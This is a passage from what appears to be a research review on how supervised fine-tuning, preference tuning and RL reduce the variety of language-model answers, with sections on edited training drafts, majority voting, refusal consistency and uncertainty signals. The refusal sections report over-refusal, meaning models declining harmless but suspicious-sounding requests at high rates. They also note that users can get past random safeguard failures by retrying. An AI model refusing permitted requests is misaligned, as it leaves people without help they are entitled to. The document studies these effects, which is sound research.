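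| Gold (instructions) | 0.75 | 2.7 | 1.556 → 1.515 | 2.6% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 0.14 | 1.2 | 1.052 → 1.038 | 1.3% |
| Nectar (dialogue) | 0.12 | 1.1 | 0.909 → 0.893 | 1.8% |

The two datasets whose answers varied most gained the most, as the formula predicts, though the bottom two are in the wrong order. Adding a second answer also doubled the number of training examples, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

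### Varying the answers without adding data

Amin and colleagues avoid that problem in another experiment. They built a dataset with four paraphrases of each prompt and four valid answers. The answers were clearly different in one version and near-duplicates in the other. Both versions had the same number of examples, so the experiment comes close to comparing answers written from scratch with edits of similar drafts.

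| Training data for each item | Loss on unseen answers |
|---|---|
| One prompt, one answer | 1.691 |
| One prompt, four different answers | 1.622 |
| Four paraphrases, four different answers | 1.616 |
| Four paraphrases, four similar answers | 1.630 |

The different answers worked better, but only by 0.014. Four similar answers still gave about 80% of the improvement that the different answers gave over a single example. In samples from the models, the two versions covered the reference answers about equally well (0.712 for different answers and 0.714 for similar ones). Amin and colleagues call the version with similar answers substantially weaker, which seems too strong for a gap this small. The small difference is mildly reassuring for edited drafts, though the test measured how well the models predicted reference answers more than how varied their own answers were.

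The experiment also shows how a model can learn variety from a dataset with only one answer per prompt. Large datasets contain many near-identical requests, and the different answers to them work like several answers to one prompt. If the drafts for all those requests frame the answer the same way, the model loses that source of variety.

Board games show more clearly what a model loses, because a program can list every best move. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on tic-tac-toe and three variants of it. They made two kinds of training set from the same positions, with the same number of examples. For a position with three best moves, one set showed each move once and the other showed the same move three times. They then sampled eight moves from the model in each of 200 positions per game.

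Becoming more accurate necessarily removes some variety, since a good player stops making bad moves. To allow for this, they calculated the most entropy a player could have at a given accuracy. In a position with $n$ legal moves, $k$ of them best, a player who picks a best move with probability $p$ can have at most

$$h(p) + p \log_2 k + (1-p)\log_2(n-k)$$

bits of entropy, where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. With six legal moves, three of them best, a player who is right 90% of the time can have up to 2.05 bits. Even a perfect player can have 1.58 bits by choosing equally among the three best moves. A player who always makes the same best move has none.

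Models trained on a single best move fell well below this limit. They lost much of their variety in the first few rounds of training, before they became accurate, so improved play can't explain the whole loss. Models trained on all the best moves stayed closer to the limit. Reasoning before moving also reduced variety in 21 of 24 comparisons, but it clearly improved accuracy in only one of the four games. Only models that combined reasoning with training on all the best moves consistently kept some variety at fairly high accuracy.

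The narrowest models were narrow partly because cross-entropy training is expected to have that effect on such data. Their data had only one move for each position, so a perfect fit would always play that move. Edited drafts are much less uniform, so the more relevant result is that the models trained on all the best moves still fell short of the limit, which suggests some narrowing beyond what was in their data.

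Using several models to produce drafts may also help. Schaffelder and Gatt compared fine-tuning on human answers with fine-tuning on model answers. For one dataset, they divided the prompts among four models, and for another they used a single Llama model. The table gives the perplexity of the fine-tuned models' answers, measured with the original Llama, so a higher number means less predictable text.

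| Source of the training answers | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra fine-tuning | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| One Llama model of the same size | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Four models of similar size | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Training on answers from four models instead of one moved the scores only a small part of the way toward those from training on human answers. Predictability is an imperfect measure of variety. A model could give the same unusual answer every time and still score as varied, and human answers may be harder for Llama to predict simply because people write differently. Both Llamas were already finished assistants, and in the single-source condition they trained on text from their own model, so it isn't surprising that their answers became more predictable to the original model.

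### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

All of these experiments stop after SFT. Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3 through every stage to see what later training does. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from each of 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, at a temperature of 0.6. The prompts covered 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. For models that reason first, they compared only the final answers.

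The Think and Instruct lines went through the same stages with different data:

- Think's SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model. Its DPO used about 200,000 pairs of answers.
- Instruct's SFT used about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including three generations of OpenAI's GPT models, with the reasoning removed. Its DPO used about 260,000 pairs, some from longer conversations and some ranked by a GPT model.

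The table shows the change in semantic distance at each stage as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| RL | +4 | −5 |
| Left at the end | 38% | 34% |

Think lost most of its variety at SFT, while Instruct lost much of it later, at DPO. The average effective number of answers fell from about 3.4 out of 16 in the base model to about 1.8 in both finished models. RL-Zero, which skips SFT and DPO, kept 93% of the base model's semantic distance. But it was a much weaker assistant. Its versions solved 50–61% of a set of school math problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

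Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference at SFT to the number of sources. Two related teachers give similar answers, and a model that imitates them learns a narrow range. This fits the cross-entropy account, but the comparison's most serious weakness is that Instruct's SFT started from Think after SFT, rather than from the base model. Think had already lost 62% of its variety, and on the median task Instruct recovered 40% of what Think had lost. The 38% is therefore the net result of two rounds of SFT, and nobody knows what Instruct's data alone would have done to the base model. The recovery suggests that a second round of SFT on more varied data can partly undo the effect of the first.

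The data in both lines is also mostly model-written, so the study compares fewer model sources with more, not edited drafts with human writing. The two SFT datasets differ in subject and format as well as in the number of sources. The researchers tested one of these differences by making the Think models answer without reasoning. This hurt accuracy on many tasks but didn't restore variety, so the narrowing isn't just an effect of reasoning before each answer.

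Instruct's data didn't have the advantage on every task either. The paper's detailed results show a larger SFT loss for Instruct than for Think on two of the 15 tasks, one testing whether models follow precise instructions (51% against 45%) and one using real user requests (61% against 52%). The losses were equal on one coding task. The paper's text, however, says Think's loss was larger on all 15. Six of the benchmarks overlapped noticeably with the training data, but the researchers found the same pattern on the others.

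Sampling from the base model at a lower temperature than its developers recommend reduced the model's variety by 11%, far less than the loss at SFT.

### Later training closes most of the gap

The finished models are the best argument that narrow SFT data does little lasting harm. After SFT, Instruct had 62% of the base model's variety left and Think had 38%. By the end of training, Instruct had lost its lead, and Think was slightly ahead on 11 of the 15 tasks. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affects when and how suddenly a model loses variety, but not how much it has left at the end. If they are right, DPO may remove the extra variety a developer gets by paying for from-scratch answers.

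The two lines differ more on individual tasks than in their averages. This table shows the percentage of the base model's semantic distance that remained on five tasks.

| Task | After SFT: Think | After SFT: Instruct | Finished: Think | Finished: Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news articles (XSum) | 20 | 63 | 20 | 18 |
| Predicting what code will output (CRUXEval) | 40 | 91 | 38 | 26 |
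| School math problems (GSM8K) | 36 | 61 | 30 | 45 |
| Questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 34 | 92 | 21 | 33 |
| Real user requests (WildBench) | 48 | 39 | 52 | 35 |

Later training reduced the average gap between the lines across all 15 tasks, regardless of which was ahead, from about 26 percentage points after SFT to about 9. A 43-point gap on news summaries almost vanished, but the gap on real user requests grew from 9 points to 17. The remaining differences didn't consistently favor the line with more varied SFT data.

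This matters for edited drafts because the initial difference is probably smaller. In the translation and essay-writing studies, working from a model's text changed measures of variety by a few percent to about 10%. Such a difference would be hard to detect in a finished assistant if later training shrank it by two-thirds.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest a reason for the convergence. DPO favors a model's most likely good answers and suppresses the less likely ones, so a model that still gives many kinds of answers can lose a lot of variety. In a model that has already narrowed, the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what it would produce anyway, so DPO has little variety left to remove. They didn't test this explanation directly, and it doesn't fit every task. On school math problems, DPO restored 21 points of variety to Instruct, and RL then removed 37.

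### Which stage narrows most

If preference tuning causes most of the loss of variety in other models too, there is less reason to worry about SFT data. Earlier studies disagree about which stage causes the most loss. As Karouzos and colleagues recount, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found the steepest drop at DPO when models wrote narratives, and O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) found it during training on a reward, in creative tasks. Dang and colleagues (2025), who studied reasoning, traced the loss to SFT. The same stage is unlikely to be responsible in every case, since DPO removed far more variety from Olmo 3 Instruct than from Olmo 3 Think.

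Part of the disagreement probably comes from the order of training. SFT comes before DPO, so narrow SFT data can remove variety that DPO would otherwise have removed. Studies of models with broad SFT data will therefore tend to find the loss at DPO, as in the Instruct line. The drop in variety at SFT is thus a poor measure of how much variety better SFT data would save in the finished model. The only reliable test is to change the SFT data, keep all later training the same, and compare the finished models.

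### What a common floor leaves open

Olmo 3 doesn't provide that test. Both finished models started from the same narrow SFT model, which may be why they ended up with similar amounts of variety. A base model trained directly on varied SFT data might have kept more. The test would also require training both models on the same DPO data, but Olmo 3 used different DPO data for each.

Two models can also keep the same amount of variety but different answers. Suppose DPO gives 95% of the probability to whichever framing was most common after SFT. A model trained on from-scratch answers would keep the framing that 40% of writers chose, while a model trained on edited drafts would keep the draft model's most common framing, which might be one that only 8% of writers would have chosen. Both would have the same effective number of answers, so a study that measured only variety would find no difference.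 Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't identify which perspectives a model has lost.

Editing can also affect the later training stages. When annotators edit the preferred answers, as Meta's did, preference tuning can reinforce patterns in the model's drafts. An experiment that kept the preference data the same would isolate the effect of SFT but miss this effect of editing.

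Finally, some developers stop after SFT. For example, a company that adapts an open model to its own customer service may have a few thousand edited answers and no preference data. No later stage then makes up for the loss that SFT causes, so it remains in the model that customers use.

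## Factual and safety-critical answers: when convergence is wanted

Every customer who asks a company's assistant how long a warranty lasts should get the same answer. For questions like this, most of the differences that matter between example answers are errors. Suppose 100 annotators answer the question from scratch and ten get it wrong, each in a different way. A model that fits those answers well will be wrong about one time in ten. If the same annotators edit a correct draft instead, perhaps one of them introduces an error, and a model that fits these less varied answers well will be wrong about one time in a hundred.

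The same reasoning applies to safety, where a developer wants the assistant to give the same warning, or refuse the same request, every time. But convergence helps only if the draft is right. If several editors miss the same plausible mistake, the model learns it as the standard answer.

### How much of the lost variety was error

Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of Olmo 3's lost variety was error removal by comparing the loss among all answers with the loss among only the correct ones. For example, if semantic distance fell by 0.10 among all answers during training and by 0.06 among the correct ones, 60% of the loss would be narrowing among correct answers and 40% would be error removal.

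They report that narrowing among correct answers made up 83% of the loss of variety on IFEval, a test of precise instructions such as a required length. The share was 57–64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and under 10% on HumanEval, another coding test. It is probably highest on IFEval because thousands of different texts can satisfy an instruction about length, so a model can become much more uniform without becoming more correct. On HumanEval, most of the base model's variety consisted of programs that didn't work.

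The table shows a check of these shares for the finished Instruct model, calculated from the paper's detailed results. Each pair of figures gives the distance among all answers, then among correct answers.

| Task | Base model | Finished Instruct | Narrowing among correct answers, calculated | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349, 0.333 | 0.154, 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 0.172, 0.135 | 0.078, 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
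| Algebra | 0.146, 0.119 | 0.057, 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| Geometry | 0.198, 0.145 | 0.101, 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
| MBPP (code) | 0.291, 0.196 | 0.069, 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.411, 0.123 | 0.093, 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

Most of the calculated shares are a little higher than the reported ones, but the one for MBPP is far higher. On that task, 38% is the share error removal would account for, so the paper may have switched the two parts. The finished Think model gives a similar result for MBPP (65%). If the calculated figures are right, error removal was the smaller part of the loss on five of the six tasks, which weakens the claim that convergence on checkable questions is mostly quality control.

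The HumanEval result is also less reassuring than it looks, because the two models' distances among correct answers come from different sets of problems. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems in 16 attempts each, so its distance comes from at most 23 problems, presumably easy ones. The finished Instruct model solved 98% of the 164.

Still, a large share of a small loss may not matter to anyone. On GSM8K, the base model's correct solutions amounted to 1.7 effective answers per problem, and the finished Think model's to 1.3. That difference would not matter to someone who only needs the result. The narrowing was easier to see on MBPP, where a 0-to-1 measure of how much correct programs differ in structure, rather than in text, fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. A programmer who needs one working function loses little from this, but a team that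 wants independent implementations to check against each other loses more.

Narrower SFT data didn't leave the finished Think model with less varied correct answers. Think's correct answers were slightly more varied than Instruct's on four of the five tasks with figures for both finished models, with GSM8K the exception.

A program can't check summaries, so Karouzos and colleagues had a language model compare each one with a human-written summary. On one set of news articles, Think kept 30% of the base model's variety after SFT, while Instruct kept 80%. The judge chose Think's summaries over the human ones 97% of the time and Instruct's 20% of the time. On Reddit posts, Instruct was again more varied, but its summaries also beat the human ones more often than Think's did, 72% of the time versus 32%. So the news result shows that a much narrower model can write better summaries, but narrowness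 alone doesn't explain why.

### What voting can fix

Majority voting is a well-known use of variety on questions with a single right answer. A program samples many answers and keeps the most common one. This works when correct solutions agree and wrong ones differ from each other. Suppose seven of 16 solutions to a sum give the correct answer, 17, and the other nine give six different wrong numbers, none more than twice. The vote picks 17 even though most of the solutions are wrong.

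The table shows the percentage of questions each Olmo 3 model got right with one answer and then with a vote among 16.

| Task | Base model | Finished Think | Finished Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.0 → 80.4 | 93.0 → 93.4 | about 80 → 87.6 |
| Predicting what code will output (CRUXEval) | 16.4 → 36.0 | 15.8 → 29.4 | 18.0 → 21.0 |
| Questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 10.0 → 8.6 | 8.6 → 6.9 | 8.1 → 8.0 |

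On GSM8K, voting added 24 points for the base model and 0.4 for Think. Think gained little mainly because it was already right on most problems and tended to repeat its mistakes on the rest. Karouzos and colleagues instead explain that 16 nearly identical correct answers carry no more information than one, but a vote counts only the final results, so it doesn't matter whether the correct solutions took different routes. Even with 16 attempts, the base model was less accurate than Think was with one, so the narrower model is clearly better for someone who wants a correct answer with little compute.

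A fairer test of variety compares models that start out equally accurate. On algebra, an RL-Zero model and a version of Think that had to answer without reasoning were each right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for Think. This suggests that variety helps when a model is often wrong, although Think's training hadn't prepared it to answer without reasoning.

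Answers can become more alike without becoming more accurate, even on a task like CRUXEval, where a program can check every answer. After SFT, Instruct was right 32.4% of the time with one answer and 43.5% with a vote among several. By the end of training, its answers on this task had lost most of their variety, and those figures had fallen to 18.0% and 21.0%.

Voting lowered the accuracy of every version of Olmo 3 on TruthfulQA. When most of a model's answers repeat a popular myth, voting selects the myth. Karouzos and colleagues say that narrowing amplifies the error, but voting also lowered the base model's accuracy, so the model must have absorbed many of these misconceptions before fine-tuning. The chance that at least one of 16 answers is right is a better sign of harm. It fell from 28.5% in the base model to 19.3% in Think and 19.6% in Instruct, so the finished models had stopped giving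 some correct answers that the base model gave occasionally. All single-answer scores were between 7% and 12%, low enough to suggest that automatic scoring missed some correct answers, so small differences here may not mean much.

Editors can repeat this failure when they prepare training data. Ten editors who believe the same myth will all approve a draft that contains it. Asking each editor to check the fact against a source should help more than adding another editor.

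### Why uniform answers may be easier to learn from

Edited drafts may have another advantage besides accuracy. Several experiments suggest that models learn better from answers written in a consistent style or in wording to which they already assign high probability.

*SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of answer to the same prompts: human-written answers, a model's rewrites of those answers that kept the content but changed the wording, and answers the model wrote itself. The researchers fine-tuned a coding model on answers to 944 coding questions from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and Llama-3-8B on answers to 407 general prompts. The win rate in the table is how often a language model judge preferred the fine-tuned model's answer to one from GPT-4, adjusted for length.

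| Training answers | Coding, pass@1 | Coding, pass@10 | General prompts, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 26.6% | 41.6% | 1.9% |
| Human, reworded by GPT-3.5 | 29.8% | 46.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.0% | 47.1% | 5.7% |
| Human, reworded by Llama-2-13B | 26.6% | 41.9% | 3.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 26.4% | 40.0% | 6.2% |

Rewording the human answers with GPT-3.5 made their style more uniform and improved the trained model on both sets, even though GPT-4 rated the reworded answers about as helpful and correct as the originals. Training on GPT-3.5's own answers, which were also more predictable in content, improved the model more. The pass@10 column is the most relevant to harm. If uniform training answers had reduced the coding model's useful variety, its chance of solving a problem in ten attempts should have fallen, but it rose from 41.6% to 47.1%.

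Consistency didn't make up for bad answers in coding. Llama-2-13B's own answers scored below 2 for both helpfulness and correctness, while the human answers scored above 3, and training on the model's answers gave no advantage. On general prompts, however, training on the model's answers produced one of the highest win rates, even though they were rated lower than the human ones. The judge was a chat model and may have favored answers that sounded like a chat model's. All the win rates were also very low, so the general results are weaker evidence than the coding results, which came from running the programs.

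Li and colleagues then trained a program to pick out examples with a consistent style. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these examples had a win rate of 5.6%, compared with 3.9% for the version its developers had fine-tuned on about 320,000. The developers trained their version separately, so the examples may not be the only difference. Li and colleagues had also trained the program to rank the style of model-written answers above that of human ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of consistency from that of resemblance to GPT-3.5. When all the answers came from one model, picking the most consistent ones rarely improved results by more than 3 points. A developer whose edited drafts come from a single model has probably gained most of this benefit already.

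Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) came closer to testing edited drafts in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*. They had a model answer up to 1,000 questions from each of several datasets, then told GPT-4 to copy the correct parts of each answer and change as little as possible in the rest. They fine-tuned the same model on the corrected answers and compared it with versions trained on human answers and on GPT-4's own answers. The table gives the percentage of test questions each version got right.

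| Test | Mistral-7B: human answers | Mistral-7B: corrected drafts | Mistral-7B: GPT-4 answers | Llama-2-13B: human answers | Llama-2-13B: corrected drafts | Llama-2-13B: GPT-4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.4 | 56.2 | 59.7 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 42.8 |
| Algebra | 20.6 | 31.4 | 30.2 | 12.6 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Common sense (ECQA) | 68.0 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 63.1 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| MBPP | 27.6 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
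| HumanEval | 32.3 | 40.9 | 36.5 | 14.6 | 21.3 | 15.8 |

Corrected drafts beat human answers in nine of the ten comparisons and tied in the other. They did about as well as GPT-4's own answers, although GPT-4 often missed mistakes it was supposed to correct. The corrected drafts were shorter than GPT-4's answers on average, so extra detail can't explain why they worked so well.

Ren and colleagues attribute the result to familiarity, which they measured by perplexity. Text is more familiar to a model if the model already gives it a higher probability. To test this explanation, they had GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 answer each question and then reword its answer, and they sorted the versions into a more familiar set and a less familiar one. Models trained on the more familiar set did better in all 12 comparisons, though some differences were tiny. The largest difference was on GSM8K, where Llama scored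 43.3% after training on the more familiar versions of Claude's answers and 32.6% after training on the less familiar ones. Some rewordings may have been clumsier or less accurate, which would exaggerate the effect of familiarity.

Unfamiliar wording also seemed to damage other skills. Mistral solved 41.3% of the GSM8K problems before this training, 25.8% after training on human answers to common-sense questions, and 46.2% after training on GPT-4's answers to the same questions.

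The experiment differs from an annotation project in two important ways. The editor was a model, so the corrected drafts contained no human writing, and the human answers came from existing datasets, where solutions are often terse. A skilled annotator who writes a full explanation from scratch might produce much better results than those in the human column. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) gives some idea of how much wording contributes. When a model reworded the human GSM8K solutions, Mistral's accuracy after training rose from 44.2% to 50.2%, but GPT-4's own solutions raised it to 62.0%. On MBPP, rewording lowered accuracy slightly, from 32.5% to 30.6%.

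Familiar answers can also be bad. In another experiment, Ren and colleagues trained Mistral on its own answers to the common-sense questions, keeping only those with the right final choice. It scored 58.6%, compared with 68.0% when trained on human answers. Many of the kept answers reached the right choice through bad reasoning, which an editor who checks only a draft's conclusion would also miss.

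A developer who wants uniform answers can still keep the prompts varied. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, took about 450,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots and had one strong model answer all of them. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.82 out of 10 on a conversation test after training on these answers, and 4.15 after training on the best of the original replies, which came from 25 different models. The original models were older and weaker, so this is weak evidence about uniformity, though it does show that a better source can easily outweigh a more varied one. In a cleaner comparison, with the same model answering and the same number of examples, human-written prompts led to a score of 6.20 and model-written prompts to 5.61. Editing drafts changes only the answers, so it doesn't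 reduce the variety of the prompts.

### One safety decision, many wordings

If someone asks whether they can mix bleach and ammonia, the assistant should say no every time, though its wording can vary. Developers want the same decision each time, but uniform wording can lead to worse decisions.

Kim and Kim (2026) separated the two in *Refuse without Refusal*. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals of harmful requests, changing only how the refusals were written. In the standard version, each refusal opened with a stock statement that the model couldn't help and then gave a reason. Other versions varied that statement, replaced it or left it out. Kim and Kim then tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look suspicious, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied.

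| How the training refusals were written | Harmful requests, first test | Harmful requests, second test | Harmless requests, first test | Harmless requests, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then a reason | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then a reason | 2% | 4% | 44% | 46% |
| One of 15 varied statements, then a reason | 2% | 2% | 55% | 55% |
| A reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |

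Varying the statement raised compliance with harmless requests from about 40% to 55% without increasing compliance on either harmful test. Dropping the statement raised compliance with harmless requests further, but compliance on the second harmful test also rose, from 2% to 6%. In a separate comparison, the model complied with 80% of the harmless requests in the first test when the reasons named the particular danger in a request, compared with 66% when the reasons were general. Compliance with harmful requests was also slightly higher with specific reasons.

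The polite opening is the most informative case for edited drafts. Starting every refusal in the training data with the same few words, which had nothing to do with safety, was enough to make the model refuse many more harmless requests. Kim and Kim think that a fixed opening teaches a model to react to alarming words instead of to what the person wants. Editors tend to keep such openings, so a project that edits a model's refusals could easily produce this kind of data. Checking the answers one at a time would miss the problem, because every refusal would be correct.

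The same problem appears with other datasets. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), researchers trained models on refusals written by GPT-4o. The two larger models then resisted more than 90% of harmful requests, but their refusal rate on requests that only looked harmful rose above 20%. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a remedy that also depends on choosing the right variety of training data. The researchers added harmless examples containing the same suspicious phrases as the harmful ones, and 248 of these gave a better balance of safety and helpfulness than about 22,000 ordinary instructions. A developer can therefore keep refusals consistent and reduce mistaken ones by adding requests that resemble harmful ones but deserve an answer.

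### Scattered and concentrated failures

An average failure rate doesn't show which users the failures affect. For example, one assistant might always give a dangerous answer to one of 1,000 possible safety questions and never fail on the rest. Another might give a dangerous answer to any of the 1,000 questions one time in 1,000, at random.

| | Fails on one question, always | Fails on every question, rarely |
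|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Questions with at least one failure if someone asks each ten times | 0.1% | 1% |
| Failure rate on the worst question | 100% | 0.1% |
| Chance that a test of 100 questions finds a failure, one answer each | 10% | 9.5% |
| Chance that the same test finds a failure, ten answers each | 10% | 63% |
| Average failure rate if the assistant takes a majority of three answers | 0.1% | 0.0003% |

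The first assistant gives the dangerous answer to everyone who asks the question it gets wrong, however many times they ask. The developer can find the problem only by testing that question, and repeating other tests won't help. Once someone finds it, the failure is easy to reproduce and perhaps to fix. Repeated testing does expose the second assistant's failures, and voting nearly eliminates them, but a persistent person can use them to get past a safeguard by trying again.

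Real failures seem to lie between the two and to cluster strongly. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) collected harmless requests phrased like attempts to trick a model and sampled four answers to each from an 8-billion-parameter model. The model wrongly refused 17.5% of the time. If those refusals had fallen at random, it would have refused all four times on about 0.1% of the requests, but it did so on about 9%. Many users would get an answer within two tries, but some would keep getting refusals as long as they used the same words.

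In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much models' answers to harmful requests vary. He gave 876 requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, sampling 20 answers from each model at four temperatures. Another model labeled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Much of this variation was between refusals and partial answers. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests whose label changed fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

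Some of the remaining variation came from the labeling. In at least nine of the 81 cases where one model's decision seemed to change at temperature 0, the model gave five identical answers and the judge labeled them differently. When Larsen kept only the answers on which two judges agreed, the share of requests with a changed label fell from 26.8% to 17.5% for the two models that both judges had labeled. This filter may have removed some real borderline cases along with the labeling mistakes.

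Consistency depended on the subject. On requests about self-harm, an average of 99% of the answers to each request shared the same label, although there were only 15 such requests. On requests for copyrighted text, the average was 57%. Larsen suggests that models answer less consistently when the line between harmful and harmless requests is unclear. Clear and uniform example answers might help most with these borderline requests, but only if annotators first agree on the right decision. Editing drafts from one model would make the examples more uniform without settling which decision is right.

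Consistency is also different from caution. Gemma 3 12B had the most stable decisions of the four models but the lowest refusal rate, 78.5%. Qwen 3 8B refused 92.5% of the time but was among the least stable. A developer who measures only consistency could choose a model that reliably does the wrong thing.

Edited drafts could lower the average failure rate while concentrating the failures on fewer questions. Suppose people writing from scratch make a dangerous mistake in 5% of their answers, spread evenly over all the questions, while a model's drafts are wrong on 5% of the questions, always in the same way. If editors catch 80% of the draft mistakes, only 1% of the edited answers are wrong. But on the questions where the drafts were wrong, 20% of the edited answers still contain the mistake, compared with 5% when people write from scratch. If a mistake is too subtle for any editor to notice,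 every training example for that question will contain it.

No published study seems to have measured which pattern results from editing. A developer can keep using drafts and still reduce the risk by giving editors drafts from two or three unrelated models for the most dangerous questions. Disagreement between the drafts gives the editor a reason to look up the answer, which a single confident draft would not.

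## Whether a narrower assistant can still show its uncertainty

If an assistant gives two different dates when asked the same question twice, the user has a good reason to look the date up. If it gives the same date every time, the user loses that warning, whether or not the date is right. But differing answers are only one sign of doubt, and narrower training data may leave the others intact.

### Three signals of doubt

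A model's uncertainty can show in the probabilities it assigns to its tokens, in confidence stated in words ("I'm fairly sure", "about 70%"), or in disagreement between repeated samples. Disagreement is the most exposed to narrowing because it depends on the model giving varied responses. Token probabilities could rise because the model has seen the same phrasing many times, so the average over a whole answer might suggest confidence even if the one token that carries the fact is a guess. Stated confidence depends on how often the example answers express doubt and what they express doubt about.

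An assistant needs to vary its answers to the same question only if readers judge its uncertainty by how much those answers disagree. One that always replies "probably 1912, but I'm only about 60% sure" still shows its doubt. Stated confidence does have to vary between questions, because if every training answer carries the same disclaimer, the disclaimer doesn't help readers decide which answers to check.

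### Ten answers that agree

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned disagreement into a score. A program samples several answers and groups them by meaning. In the version that *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes, two answers share a group if a second model gives a probability above 0.5 that each implies the other. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, semantic entropy is

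$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Suppose six of ten answers date an event to 1912, three to 1913 and one to 1921. The score is $-(0.6 \log 0.6 + 0.3 \log 0.3 + 0.1 \log 0.1)$, or about 0.90 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If all ten answers were 1912, the score would be zero, even if the right year were 1921.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the score to detect arbitrary errors, which tend to change from one sample to the next. But *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes it as ready for use as a safety gate in clinical work, where agreement between samples would count in an answer's favor. Such a gate would let through any mistake the model repeats in every sample.

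In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well different signals detect those mistakes. They sampled 15 answers to each question from four assistants with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and separated errors that appeared in every sample from errors that varied between samples. The table gives the range of scores across the four models and two sets of questions. Each score is the probability that a signal rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

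| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly on repeated errors, since Tan and colleagues selected them for their lack of disagreement. Token probability did almost as badly, which is more worrying. The probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, did best, but they were trained and tested on the same set of questions. When the single-model probe was trained on the other set, its score on repeated errors fell to 0.69–0.79.

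Larger models made fewer errors that varied, but about as many repeated ones. All the models had already been fine-tuned as assistants, so the experiment can't show how much of the repetition came from fine-tuning.

### How often the answers collapse into one

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) looked for the cause in training. Liu sampled ten short answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions on which voting made Olmo 3 less accurate. All ten answers fell into one group on 40% of the questions when Liu grouped them by shared pairs of letters, and on 79% when Liu grouped them by embeddings.

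On the questions with one letter-pair group, disagreement scored exactly 0.5 because every question got the same value. Token entropy, which measures how unsure the model is about each next token, scored 0.603. That is a weak signal, but disagreement was also weak on the questions where answers did vary (0.572, against 0.587 for token entropy). Token entropy was more useful on school math problems, where it scored 0.724. When the model answered only the half of these problems on which it was most certain, its accuracy rose from 84.4% to 93.2%. Answer length was a better guide on the math problems, scoring 0.849.

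The share of questions whose ten answers all fall into one group depends heavily on the grouping method. On a subset of 200 questions, grouping by letter pairs produced a single group 28.5% of the time, compared with 6–9% for the standard method, which groups answers that imply each other. Liu argues that the standard method separates answers that differ only in added detail. This is plausible, since ten answers saying that watermelon seeds pass harmlessly through the body may each add a different remark. Two embedding models also produced mostly single groups, but their group counts for each question were barely correlated (0.03). Liu treats the embedding results as independent confirmation, though they could just as well mean that the measure is noisy. The letter-pair figure also depends on answer length. In a test on 50 questions, it fell from 32% to 8% when the limit on answers rose from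 40 tokens to 200.

Comparisons that keep the counting method fixed are easier to trust. When Liu grouped ten answers to each question using letter pairs, all ten fell into a single group on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the assistant. The average number of groups fell from 9.26 to 3.58. This collapse isn't inevitable, because the share of questions with a single group was 5.5% for a Llama assistant and only 1.0% for a Mistral one.

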